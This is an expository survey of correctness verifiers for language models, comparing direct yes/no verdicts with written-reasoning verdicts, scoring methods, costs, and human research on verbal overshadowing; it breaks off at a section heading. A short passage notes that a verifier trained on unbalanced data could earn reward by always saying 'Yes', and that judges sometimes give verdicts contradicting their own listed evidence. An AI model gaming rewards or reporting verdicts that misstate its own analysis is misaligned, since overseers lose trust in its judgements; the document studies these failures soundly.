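# Direct or reasoned verdicts: whether step-by-step reasoning helps a verifier judge correctness, and what it costs

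## What a correctness verifier does, and the case for letting it answer at once

A verifier is a model that judges whether a proposed solution to a problem is correct. Language models now write solutions to many problems in mathematics, programming and science, and some of those solutions contain errors that are hard to see because a wrong solution usually reads as smoothly as a right one. A common remedy is to have the model attempt the same problem several times and pass each attempt, or candidate solution, to a verifier. The verifier returns a binary judgement of correct or incorrect. Most verifiers are themselves language models, and sometimes the same model both writes and judges the solutions.

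A verifier can answer at once, or it can first write out its reasoning, going through the solution line by line. Writing out the reasoning takes time and costs money, and researchers disagree about how often it improves accuracy.

One problem in GSM8K, a widely used set of school-level word problems, concerns a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, so she makes $18. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) quotes an attempt by LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a model that is weak by current standards: 16 × 3 = 48, then 48 − 3 = 45, then 45 − 4 = 41, then 2 × 41 = 82. Every equation is true, but a good verifier rejects the answer because nothing in the problem calls for multiplying the eggs laid by the eggs eaten.

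### What verifiers are for

The best-known use of a verifier is picking an answer from several candidates. This is a form of test-time scaling, which means spending more computation when running a model, for instance on more attempts or checks, without changing the model itself. In best-of-N, a model samples N candidate solutions, the verifier scores each one by how likely it is to be correct, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This can only work if at least one candidate is correct. The main alternative, self-consistency, uses no verifier. It samples many solutions and keeps the most common final answer. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* that, to beat this majority vote, a verifier must agree with the majority when it is right and find the correct minority solution when it is wrong.

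Verifiers can also filter candidates, with the system discarding those the verifier rejects and keeping the rest. Developers filter training data similarly, and *VeriFine* (2026) lists this as a standard use of verification, along with selecting outputs, monitoring them and supplying rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training uses rewards to strengthen whatever produced the high-scoring ones. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same verifier scores to choose among attempts, reward a model in training, and track the progress of an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps).

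Quick verdicts can also be used to stop reasoning early, since models that reason at length often keep checking after they have reached the answer. *FlashThink* (2025) has a second model read the reasoning so far and output only "yes" or "no" on whether it is enough to solve the question. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Solve-Detect-Verify*, pause the solving model when it writes a hesitation word such as "hmm", ask whether the solution is complete, and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". A verifier checks the solution for errors only after this step. Completeness is different from correctness, but the quick check has the same yes-or-no form and may run many times within a single solution, so the amount of compute it uses matters a good deal.

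### Direct and reasoned verdicts

A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Candidate solutions usually contain one already. Direct and reasoned verdicts differ in whether the verifier also writes its own.

In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained both direct and reasoned verifiers. The direct verifier reads the problem and the solution, is asked "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and replies with a single token (a word or a piece of one). The reasoned verifier writes a step-by-step critique before being asked the same question. In *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, V, Rathee and Anand (2025) describe an older direct design, a classifier trained to output a correctness score and no text.

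In practice, direct and reasoned verdicts differ in how much the verifier may write. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, allow ten tokens for what they call a quick verdict and up to 8,192 for a reasoned one. Many recent models also have a thinking mode, in which they write long reasoning before the answer, and some let the user turn it off. Turning it off does not guarantee a direct verdict. *Thinking Inertia: LLMs Keep Thinking When Told Not To* (2026) tests whether doing so removes the visible reasoning before an answer. A numerical score does not prove that a verdict was direct either. Kwok and colleagues read their scores from token probabilities, but they prompt the model to analyse the candidates carefully first.

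### Why plain accuracy misleads

Suppose a model writes 100 solutions and 70 of them are correct. A verifier that accepts every solution is 70% accurate but useless, because it can't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

Suppose a stricter verifier accepts 43 of the 70 correct solutions and rejects 27 of the 30 incorrect ones. It has the same 70% accuracy as the first verifier, even though 43 of the 46 solutions it accepts are correct. Filtering with it therefore raises the share of correct solutions from 70% to about 93%, a benefit that accuracy doesn't measure.

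A verifier's true positive rate is the share of correct solutions it accepts, and its true negative rate is the share of incorrect solutions it rejects. Together, these rates distinguish the verifier that always says yes, which has rates of 100% and 0%, from the stricter one, which has 61% and 90%. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports both rates and their average, balanced accuracy, on which the verifier that always says yes gets only 50%. The paper also tests each verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions where the problem allows it.

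The share of accepted solutions that are correct depends on the mix of solutions as well as the verifier's rates. If the stricter verifier judges 100 solutions to a harder problem, only 10 of which are correct, and its rates stay the same, it accepts about six correct solutions and nine incorrect ones, so most of the solutions it accepts are now wrong.

Which rate matters more depends on how the verifier is used. When it decides whether to stop early, rejecting a correct solution wastes some computation, while accepting an incorrect one ends the work with a wrong answer. In training, accepting an incorrect solution rewards a mistake. On a hard problem where only one candidate in fifty is correct, a verifier with a low true positive rate may reject the only correct solution.

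### Three jobs under one name

Hegde notes that researchers use "verification" for settings that differ in what the verifier may consult, which makes their results hard to compare. The difference is large enough to change the task.

In one setting, the verifier receives a reference answer, which is a known correct answer. Laddha and colleagues give their judges the question, the student model's solution and the reference, which for some datasets is a full worked solution. For a quick verdict, they prompt the judge to look only at the final answer. In the duck-egg problem, the judge only has to recognize that 82 is not 18. Some comparisons are harder, since "2 hours" and "120 minutes" are the same answer in different words, but the verifier doesn't need to be able to solve the problem.

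Without a reference, the verifier must determine that 82 is wrong from the question and the solution alone. The arithmetic is correct, so the verifier has to detect that the plan makes no sense. Zhou and colleagues set out to study this setting, which matters when a system picks among new solutions to a problem without being given the answer.

Many benchmarks for AI judges instead test whether a judge can pick the better of two responses. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses three of them, JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and describes each example as a prompt, two candidate responses and a label for the preferred one. A judge can do well at this and still be a poor verifier, because both responses may be wrong even when one is better. The judge can also compare the two responses and use their disagreements to see where to look for errors. Because the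 judge must choose one response, it cannot reject both, so these benchmarks do not yield a true negative rate in the sense above.

Evidence about written reasoning from one kind of judging task may not carry over to another. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) bases the broad claim in its title on evidence from RewardBench. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that a chain of thought often hurt judges when they scored one response at a time and mostly helped when they compared two.

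### The case for answering at once

The argument for direct verdicts has four premises:

1. A yes-or-no judgement is a classification, not a derivation.
2. Deliberation lowers human accuracy on some judgements.
3. Written reasoning can do the same to language models.
4. Reasoning multiplies the cost when a verifier runs many times on each task.

If all four premises hold, a verifier should answer at once unless there is a particular reason not to. Published arguments tend to rely on one or two of the premises, usually cost, and few of their proponents would draw so strong a conclusion.

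Verification has long been treated as classification, since the older verifiers were built as classifiers. Solving a problem requires a whole chain of steps, and one bad step can spoil it, whereas a classifier only has to output one bit and may use any feature of the text that correlates with correctness. *VeriThinker* (2025) applies this view to a model checking its own work. It treats the model's decision about whether to recheck its reasoning as, in effect, a binary classification of correctness. On that account, needless rechecking comes from a poor classifier, and the solution is to train a better one.

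Research on verifiers has borrowed mostly vocabulary from the psychology of human judgment. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Daniel Kahneman described a quick, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. In *Dyve*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025) use "System 1" for a one-token check of a reasoning step and "System 2" for a written analysis. They use "System 1" partly as a criticism, because they think a bare yes or no is too simple to catch complex errors, and their verifier switches between the two. To defend direct verdicts using psychology, one would need evidence that, on tasks similar to checking a solution, people sometimes judge worse after reasoning.

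In language models, reasoning too long is called "overthinking". *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that overly long reasoning can lower performance and that wrong answers often come with longer chains than right ones. The second finding proves little by itself about whether length causes errors, since hard problems would produce both long chains and wrong answers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference* suggests that a judge starts with a spread of possible verdicts, which carries information about its uncertainty, and that writing out one line of reasoning commits it to one of them. *Reasoning Is Not Free* describes cases in which a judge that reasons widens the evaluation to include irrelevant considerations. The same paper finds that reasoning helps in mathematics and coding, so it argues for using reasoning selectively.

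The most explicit argument for answering at once is that it saves computation, and Montgomery and colleagues make it best. If a system samples N candidate solutions and writes M critiques of each, it generates N(1 + M) long texts. With 32 candidates and two critiques each, that is 96 texts. A direct verifier reads each solution once and outputs a number, so the system generates only the 32 solutions. The computation saved could be used to generate more candidates, which Montgomery and colleagues argue usually helps more than extra checking under realistic budgets. They therefore favour compute-matched comparisons, in which every method gets the same total computation, including any used for checking.

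Their argument does not depend on direct verdicts being more accurate than reasoned ones. They concede that relying on direct scores alone can do worse than a simple vote, and they recommend combining the two. *Guided by Gut*, by Ghasemabadi, Mills and colleagues, is also motivated by saving computation and sounds closer to a defence of intuition, but it uses a model's own confidence to guide its search for a solution rather than to judge a finished one.

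### The opposing case

The case against answering at once is that some errors show up only when the verifier works through the steps. *Generative Verifiers* gives an example in which a man cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to three streaming services at $10 each, with a 20% discount for bundling two of them. The candidate solution misses the word "each", prices the bundle at $8, and concludes that he saves $42 instead of $34. A verifier that only output a score gave this solution 0.999 out of 1. The verifier that wrote out its reasoning recalculated the bundle at $16 and gave the solution 0.0015, averaged over several written checks. The example shows how a wrong solution can look right until the verifier computes the price itself, but Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues chose it to make their point, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

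That bears directly on the classification premise, because a yes-or-no answer can take a lot of work to reach. Whether a 200-digit number is prime is a yes-or-no question, but answering it takes calculation. Zhou and colleagues point out that verifying is often easier than solving, and they give factoring as an example, since multiplying two primes is far easier than recovering them from their product. But multiplying them is still a calculation, so verifying can still take several steps even when it is easier than solving.

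There is also direct evidence that verifiers judge less well without step-by-step reasoning. When Zhong and colleagues tried verification without written thinking in *Solve-Detect-Verify*, the output was 27 to 40 times shorter, but the errors it flagged were much less reliable. *CoVerRL* (2026) states that reasoning is essential for effective verification. There, a small verifier trained without its thinking mode soon produced little beyond stock phrases such as "The answer is correct", and its accuracy fell. This result comes from one model and one training scheme, and a verifier built for direct verdicts from the start might do better.

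Some researchers think even written reasoning is not enough. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) has language-model agents propose what to check, run the checks as code or formal procedures where they can, and keep the results in a form others can replay. The verifier can also abstain.

A verifier that only checks each equation will pass the duck-egg solution. To reject it, the verifier has to work out what the right plan would have been, which is most of the work of solving the problem. If good verification requires this, a reasoned verdict takes about as much compute as generating another candidate solution, so it has to help more than that extra candidate would.

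## How to obtain a verdict, with and without written reasoning

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Most verifiers get their score from these probabilities or from the internal numbers that produce them. The methods differ in which numbers they use and in how much the model writes before the verdict.

### Training a classifier

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K and popularised the use of verifiers to choose among solutions. They trained a GPT-3 model on the problems just long enough to write passable solutions, sampled 100 solutions from it for every training problem, and labelled each one by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a second language model to predict the labels. To get a numerical score, they added only two parameters, which shift and scale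 the logit of one reserved token. A logit is the raw number a model computes for a token before converting it to a probability. Nobody has to read the solutions to label them, but a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning counts as correct.

The standard way to train such a classifier is with binary cross-entropy. If r is the verifier's score, between 0 and 1, the loss on each solution is:

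- −log r, if the solution is correct
- −log(1 − r), if it is incorrect

Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. Zhang and colleagues used this cross-entropy loss to train the older-style classifier in their comparison, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. Confident mistakes produce a large loss. Their classifier gave the wrong streaming-bundle solution a score of 0.999, which produces a loss of 6.9, about ten times the loss for a score of 0.5. Cobbe and colleagues used squared error instead, which gives losses of 0.998 and 0.25 for the same two scores. They found that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference.

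Cobbe and colleagues' verifier scored the solution after every token, not just at the end. This was harder to learn but eventually worked better. They suggest that it pushed the verifier to judge the reasoning throughout, whereas a single score at the end let it memorise the right answers. When the verifier picked from 100 solutions, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

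Two of their other results suggest that the verifier's checks were shallow. Accuracy rose with the number of candidates up to about 400 and then fell, apparently because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that the verifier could rate highly. A small verifier also worked well on a large model's solutions, which Cobbe and colleagues took as a sign that the verifier may often rely on coarse heuristics.

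### Asking for "Yes" or "No"

A language model can also give a direct verdict in words. Zhang and colleagues train their one-token verifier to answer the yes-or-no question with "Yes" after correct solutions and "No" after incorrect ones. Its score is the probability of "Yes":

score = p(Yes | problem, solution, question)

Best-of-N needs the probability of "Yes" because the word alone can't rank candidates that get the same verdict. If the verifier would say "Yes" to 20 of 32 candidates, the probabilities can still separate one at 0.97 from one at 0.58.

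Because the verdict is an ordinary token, the same model can keep learning to write solutions while it learns to judge them. Zhang and colleagues add the two losses together, with a weight on the solution-writing loss. Cobbe and colleagues had earlier found that their classifier improved when they also kept training it on ordinary text prediction.

The method also works without training, by asking an existing model the question. The model may then write "YES" or "yes", or begin a sentence with some other word. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) handle this by adding the probabilities of all tokens that mean yes and dividing by the total for yes and no together. If "Yes" has probability 0.55, "YES" 0.10 and "No" 0.15, the score is 0.65 / 0.80, or about 0.81. The calculation ignores the remaining 0.20, which is spread over words that mean neither.

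A program that counts every token beginning with "No" as a vote against the solution will also count " November" and "Now". The error should usually be small, because a model that has just read a yes-or-no question gives " November" almost no probability, though "Now" is a more likely way to start a reply. Listing the accepted tokens explicitly is safer.

Limited access to token probabilities is a bigger obstacle. Some commercial interfaces return probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, so if "No" is not among them, the score becomes exactly 1. Kwok and colleagues note that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 return no token probabilities at all.

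### "Discriminative" and "generative"

Researchers usually call a verifier with an added score output discriminative, and one that answers in ordinary tokens generative. This distinction differs from the one between direct and reasoned verdicts, because a generative verifier can answer without writing any reasoning, as the one-token verifier of Zhang and colleagues does.

It is also trained in nearly the same way as a classifier. Training raises log p(Yes) on correct solutions and log p(No) on incorrect ones. If "Yes" and "No" share all the probability, p(No) equals 1 − p(Yes), and the loss on the verdict is exactly binary cross-entropy. Conversely, a developer can attach a score output to a model that has just written a critique, which makes a discriminative verifier that reasons.

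When generative verifiers beat discriminative ones, the cause may be the written reasoning, the form of the output, or the extra training on solutions. Isolating the effect of reasoning requires comparing verifiers that differ only in whether they write out reasoning before giving a verdict.

### Reading the model's internal state

A single probability leaves out much of what a model has computed about a solution, and Gulati and Wunder tested how much. They had three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters solve problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a harder set of competition problems, and then judge their own answers. For each judgement, they recorded the yes-or-no score described above and the model's activations, or internal numbers, at the point where the verdict was due. They then trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict correctness from the activations. Neither the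 yes-or-no score nor the probe required the judge to write anything.

They then measured how many errors a reviewer would catch by checking only the 5% of answers with the lowest scores. With Gemma 3 12B on GSM8K, the probe's lowest 5% contained 49% of all the errors, against 26% for the yes-or-no score. With Qwen2.5 7B on MATH, it contained 17.0%, against 15.7%. The probe caught more errors in all six combinations of model and dataset, so the judges' activations held information about correctness that was missing from their verdicts.

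The probe transferred to a new dataset much less well than the yes-or-no question did. When Gulati and Wunder trained it on one dataset and used it on the other, its ranking got worse in all six cases, and the plain yes-or-no score, which needs no training, beat it in five. The two datasets also differed in the models' numerical precision and in the permitted length of answers, so the change of problems may not fully explain the drop. Fitting a probe also requires thousands of labelled answers from the same model and task.

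A verifier can skip the separate judging pass and use the internal state of the model that wrote the solution. As a model writes, it stores a key vector and a value vector for each token at each layer in a key-value cache, so it does not have to reprocess earlier text. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation*, insert one special token after the solution or partway through it. At that token, the model reads the cache through a small set of extra weights that are active only there, and a small network turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. The model's original weights do not change, so it writes solutions exactly as it did before.

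To train the extra weights, Zhuang and colleagues need a target for every position in a solution, but they only know whether the final answer was right. They start the target at 0.5 and move it in a straight line towards the outcome:

target at token t = 0.5 + (y − 0.5) × t / T

T is the length of the solution, and y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For a wrong solution, the target is 0.25 halfway through and 0 at the end. Training minimises the squared difference between the score and the target.

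This rule favors short solutions. At token 3,000, the target is 0.875 in a correct solution of 4,000 tokens but only 0.625 in a correct one of 12,000. This preference helps save computation, but it is unrelated to whether the reasoning so far is sound.

Zhuang and colleagues tested the method on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. For each problem they sampled 128 solutions, discarded the half with the lowest scores, and took a vote among the rest, weighted by score. The "Yes" probability in the table comes from asking the solver, without training it for this task, whether its answer is correct.

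| Solver and contest year | Majority vote | Weighted by p(Yes) | Weighted by One-Token Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 2024 | 75.4% | 79.1% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, 2025 | 66.5% | 66.7% | 69.3% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B, 2024 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B, 2025 | 41.8% | 42.6% | 49.6% |

The comparison with p(Yes) is somewhat unequal because only one method was trained. The scores also worked much better as weights in a vote than for selecting a single solution. When Zhuang and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring Qwen3-4B solution, accuracy was 73.4% on the 2024 problems and 53.9% on the 2025 ones, both below the plain majority vote. This fits Montgomery and colleagues' advice to combine direct scores with a vote.

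Because each check takes a single token, it can also run while the solutions are still being written. In one variant, Zhuang and colleagues scored all the solutions every 300 tokens and dropped the lower-scoring half each time. Variants of this kind reduced the amount of generated text by nearly 90%, but Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the 2024 problems was then 67.0%.

*Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Clue, a method that requires no training. Clue computes the difference between the solver's hidden states (its internal vectors of activations) at the start and end of its reasoning. It averages these differences separately for past solutions known to be correct and those known to be incorrect. It then judges a new solution by comparing that solution's difference with the two averages.

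When a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved the 2024 AIME problems, a majority vote over 64 solutions got 56.7% right, while a vote among the 16 that Clue ranked highest got 70.0%. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the gain is four problems. Liang and colleagues report that Clue helps most with small models and with models whose confidence poorly predicts their accuracy. Like One-Token Verification, Clue needs access to the model's internals, so outside users cannot apply it to companies' closed models.

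### Writing a critique first

The reasoned verifier that Zhang and colleagues built in 2024 starts from the instruction "Let's verify step by step" and writes its critique, or rationale, before the yes-or-no question. The score is again the probability of "Yes":

score = p(Yes | problem, solution, instruction, rationale, question)

The formula is the same as for a direct verdict, except that the model's context also includes the rationale. The model samples the rationale, so a second run would produce a different rationale and possibly a different score.

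Training requires examples of good rationales. People can write them, but that is expensive, and Zhang and colleagues wanted a method that would still work once models could solve problems that people could not. A model can write the rationales instead, but keeping those that end in the right verdict is a weak filter, because even a nonsensical rationale has a 50% chance of passing.

Zhang and colleagues solved this by showing the model a reference solution, known to reach the correct answer, while it wrote the rationales. This made it much easier for the model to find where the candidate went wrong. For GSM8K, they used Gemini 1.0 Pro to write the rationales and still discarded those with the wrong verdict. They then removed the reference solutions and trained the verifier, a smaller model called Gemma 2 9B, on the rationales alone, so that it learned to judge solutions without a reference,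 as it would have to in use. They found that it beat the direct versions at choosing solutions.

A verifier trained this way learns to imitate rationales that another model wrote. Newer verifiers such as Heimdall (2025), which writes long chains of thought about competition mathematics, use reinforcement learning instead. The verifier writes its own check of a solution whose correctness the developer already knows, and training makes checks that end in the right verdict more likely. No one has to supply rationales for it to imitate, and the verifier can develop ways of checking that don't appear in any training text.

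Like the filter, the reward depends only on the final verdict, so a bad check that happens to end correctly earns as much as a good one. Careful checking should still earn more than guessing over many attempts, but the reward doesn't require the written reasoning to be sound. Developers also have to balance correct and incorrect solutions in the training data. If most were correct, a verifier could earn most of the reward by always saying "Yes".

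### Why one written check ranks poorly

When a verifier gives a direct verdict, the probability of "Yes" reflects how uncertain it is. If it writes a rationale first, most of that uncertainty is gone by the time it gives the verdict, because the rationale usually already includes a conclusion about whether the solution is right.

In a fact-checking task, Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, measured the probability of a judge's verdict after it had written its reasoning. The judge read a claim and some evidence, wrote its reasoning, and then chose one of four labels: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, is conflicting, or is insufficient. Across 279 responses from the model gpt-oss-120b, the median probability of the chosen label was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. In 57 of these responses, the judge chose "supports" or "refutes" where the benchmark's answer was "conflicting",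 and "conflicting" was never among the 20 most likely tokens. Xu concludes that the model decides while writing its reasoning and that the verdict token only transcribes the decision.

That result comes from one model on a task with four labels, but an example from Zhang and colleagues suggests that yes-or-no verdicts in mathematics behave similarly. Their verifier made 32 checks of an incorrect solution to a problem about the equation of a line, and the scores averaged 0.438. This is 14/32 to three decimal places, as would happen if 14 checks had ended in a near-certain "Yes" and 18 in a near-certain "No".

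A verifier like this is hard to use for best-of-N. If it checks each of 32 candidates once and accepts 20 of them, all 20 score about 1, and the choice among them is close to random. The verdicts can still filter out the other 12.

Zhang and colleagues restore the gradation by having the verifier write K separate rationales for each solution and averaging the scores:

score = (1/K) × [p(Yes | …, rationale 1, …) + … + p(Yes | …, rationale K, …)]

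They use K = 32 unless they say otherwise. If each check ends near 0 or 1, the average is effectively the share of checks that accepted the solution, in steps of 1/32. The estimate is still rough. If the verifier accepts a solution half the time, the average of 32 checks has a standard error of about 0.09, so it will often fail to separate that solution from one accepted 60% of the time.

Averaging removes only the errors that vary from one check to the next. If the verifier overlooks the same mistake every time, averaging 32 checks will still give the wrong verdict. The verifier also has to write K rationales per candidate instead of one, so checking 32 candidates at K = 32 takes 1,024 rationales.

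Another way to recover gradation is to ask for a rating on a finer scale. Kwok and colleagues have a judge compare two attempts at a task and rate each from 1 to 20. Letters stand for the ratings, which makes it easier to look up their probabilities. An ordinary judge would report the likeliest rating. Kwok and colleagues instead take the expected rating, which weights every rating by its probability:

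score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + … + p(20) × 20

If the judge gives one attempt a 60% chance of a 17 and a 40% chance of an 18, that attempt's score is 17.4. If the other attempt has a 90% chance of a 17 and a 10% chance of an 18, its score is 17.1. An ordinary judge would give both attempts a 17.

The judge analyses the attempts before giving these verdicts, so they are not direct, and the example traces that Kwok and colleagues print come from Gemini 2.5 Flash with its thinking mode on. Unlike in Xu's test, the scores evidently keep some gradation after written reasoning, probably because the reasoning often establishes whether an attempt succeeded without determining whether it deserves a 17 or an 18.

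In one case, a judge compared the same two attempts to speed up a database query 100 times. Only one attempt passed the hidden test. An ordinary judge with a five-point scale preferred the right attempt 12 times and called a tie the other 88 times. Using the expected rating, which averages the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities, the judge preferred the right attempt 69 times on the same scale and 77 times on a 20-level scale. Breaking the 88 ties by coin flip would have given about 56 correct preferences, so the probabilities contained information about which attempt was right.

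When a model's token probabilities are unavailable, Kwok and colleagues have it write the analysis, then pass that to a model whose probabilities are available, which supplies the ratings. They tested this on pairs of attempts from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. GPT-5.5's own whole-number ratings were higher for the correct attempt in 74.9% of comparisons, and passing its analysis to Gemini 2.5 Flash raised this to 80.1%. The gain may come entirely from breaking ties, because 10.9% of GPT-5.5's comparisons were ties, which counted as failures, and deciding those by coin flip would also have brought it to just over 80%.

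The full method combines the 20-level scale with eight repeated evaluations and three criteria, so each comparison averages 24 ratings per attempt. Choosing among five GPT-5.5 attempts at each Terminal-Bench task, it raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%; perfect choices would have reached 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, it raised the rate from 76.1% to 78.2%, and the maximum was 84.4%. Repetition accounted for part of the gain. In a separate test on pairs, increasing the number of evaluations from one to 16 raised the judge's accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%.

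A verdict can also fail to follow from the rationale written before it. In another experiment, Xu had judges list the evidence for and against each claim before choosing a label. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly chose "supports" or "refutes" for 27 claims whose evidence conflicted, and in 18 of those cases it had listed evidence against its chosen label. Claude Sonnet 5 did the same in 23 of 33 such errors. A developer who reads the rationale to see why a verifier accepted a solution may therefore find an objection that the verdict does not reflect.

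### Verdicts that are missing or in the wrong place

Direct verdicts also have practical faults. Xu first tried to get a graded score by making the judge answer with a single letter. The letter was not always the first token of the reply, so a program that read only the first token would sometimes have missed it. At the position where the letter appeared, the main alternatives were punctuation marks and fragments of words. The other three verdict letters each had a probability below one in ten billion, far too small to be useful for ranking. The models that Gulati and Wunder tested gave usable scores immediately, so a developer has to check this for each model and prompt.

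Under a strict length limit, such as the ten tokens that Laddha and colleagues allow, a model that always reasons first will use all its tokens on the opening words of its reasoning and never reach a verdict.

The measured accuracy depends on how the program treats a missing verdict. If the program counts it as a rejection, a verifier that never gives a verdict appears to have a true positive rate of 0% and a true negative rate of 100%. If the program drops these cases, the reported accuracy covers only the solutions on which the model answered quickly, and those may be the easy ones. In either case, an experiment could seem to show that direct verdicts are inaccurate when the model never gave one.

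Reporting the number of missing verdicts exposes the problem. Xu reports that two of Claude Sonnet 5's 285 replies had no verdict, keeps both in the totals, and states how they count. Raising the limit would let the model finish, but the verdict would then be a reasoned one. A developer can instead read the probabilities the model gives "Yes" and "No" as the first word of its reply, as Gulati and Wunder do. If the model always reasons before answering, both probabilities may be tiny, and dividing one by their sum can turn noise into a score that looks confident.

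## When deliberation lowers and raises human accuracy

Part of the case for direct verdicts comes from psychology. Several experiments have found that people judge worse after putting their thoughts into words, but others have found that thinking for longer helps. The two sets of experiments used very different tasks, so their relevance here depends largely on which tasks are more like checking a proof, a sum or a program.

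### Describing a face

In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. Half of them wrote a description of the robber, while the other half did an unrelated writing task. Everyone then tried to pick the robber out of a line-up of eight photographs. In one experiment, 17 of the 44 people who had described the robber picked him (39%), compared with 28 of the 44 who had done the unrelated task (64%). Psychologists call this effect verbal overshadowing.

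The finding entered the textbooks, though later studies found smaller effects, averaging about 12 percentage points in one meta-analysis. Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014) measured its size in *Registered Replication Report*, for which laboratories ran the same experiment with the original video and line-up. In the first round, 31 laboratories tested 3,727 people, who wrote their descriptions straight after the video and saw the line-up 20 minutes later. Describing the robber lowered accuracy by 4.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 7.2). In the second round, 22 laboratories tested 2,055 people, who waited 20 minutes, wrote their descriptions and went straight to the line-up. Accuracy fell by 16.3 points (12.1 to 20.5), and every laboratory found a drop.

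The organisers accidentally used the wrong order in the first round. They had meant to copy the experiment in which people described the robber just before the line-up, and they ran the second round after a participating laboratory noticed the error. The two rounds show that timing matters a great deal, but they don't show why, because the second round both lengthened the gap between the video and the description and removed the gap between the description and the line-up.

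Adding up the laboratories' counts shows what kinds of mistakes people made:

| Group | Picked the robber | Picked someone else | Said he was not present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described him just before the line-up | 38% | 25% | 37% |
| Comparison group | 54% | 25% | 21% |
| Described him 20 minutes before the line-up | 51% | 22% | 27% |
| Comparison group | 55% | 26% | 19% |

Describing the robber made people more likely to say that he wasn't in the line-up, but not more likely to pick the wrong man in either round. Alogna and colleagues suggest that describing him may have made people less willing to choose anyone, or may have distorted their memory of him. If people only became more cautious, they would also have been better at rejecting a line-up of innocent people. The experiments couldn't test this because the robber was in every line-up. In verifier terms, the replication measured the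 true positive rate but could not measure the true negative rate.

Schooler (2002), in *Verbalization Produces a Transfer Inappropriate Processing Shift*, argues that describing a face makes people process faces in the wrong way for recognising them. They attend to separate features, such as the nose or hairline, although recognition works better on the face as a whole. One piece of evidence is that describing one thing can impair memory for a different thing, which would be odd if inaccurate words were replacing a particular memory. Another is that a non-verbal task afterwards can undo the harm.

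If so, the original memory is still there. Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino point to an experiment in the 1990 paper in which limiting the time people had to choose reduced the harm from describing. They think this suggests that people retrieve the accurate visual memory before the version biased by words. This result comes closer than any other face research to supporting an immediate verdict. But the time limit reduced harm caused by describing, so the result doesn't show that it would improve the judgement of someone who had described nothing.

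The harm also depends on whether people have words for the differences they can perceive. In 1996, Joseph Melcher and Jonathan Schooler found that describing a red wine made untrained wine drinkers worse at recognising it later, but had no such effect on trained experts.

### Judging strings against a hidden grammar

The artificial grammar task is closer to a yes-or-no verdict on correctness than picking a face from eight photographs is. In this task, people decide whether strings of letters follow rules they haven't been told. Fallshore and Schooler (1993) used it in *Post-encoding Verbalization Impairs Transfer on Artificial Grammar Tasks*. Their grammar was a small network of points joined by arrows labelled with letters, and every path from the entrance to the exit spelled a legal string. For example, TSXS is legal but TPXS is not.

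Students memorised 15 strings that followed the rules of a grammar, believing they were in a memory experiment. One group then spent four minutes describing the rules they had picked up, while the other described the rules of a sport. Afterwards, both groups sorted 88 cards by whether the string on each card followed the grammar. Half of the strings did, so guessing would get about 44 right. The students who had described a sport's rules got 56.1 right on average, and those who had described the grammar's rules got 47.7. Describing the grammar's rules therefore removed about 70% of the advantage over guessing.

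This is the best human evidence that putting reasons into words can harm a yes-or-no judgement, but it comes from just 21 students. The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 15 cards for the difference, so the true effect could be large or close to zero.

The experiment built on work by the psychologist Arthur Reber, who had shown that people can sort new strings fairly well without being able to explain how. He also found that people did worse if he told them to look for rules while they memorised. Searching for rules may have left them less attention for the strings. Fallshore and Schooler ruled out this explanation in their own experiment by having students state the rules only after they had finished memorising. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), who review this literature in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* before trying the same tasks on language models, note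 that only some studies find that searching for rules makes people do worse.

Psychologists also disagree about whether people can put this knowledge into words. The experiments in *Synthetic grammar learning* suggest that people mostly learn which pairs of letters occur together, and that they know this consciously. People who studied only a list of the legal pairs judged new strings about as well as people who had studied whole strings. In Fallshore and Schooler's materials, the pair TP never occurs in a legal string, so anyone who notices this can reject TPXS. On this account, the students who did badly might have had something useful to say, but asking them for "the rules" led them to invent general principles. Asking them to list familiar and unfamiliar letter pairs might have done no harm.

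### Giving reasons for tastes and forecasts

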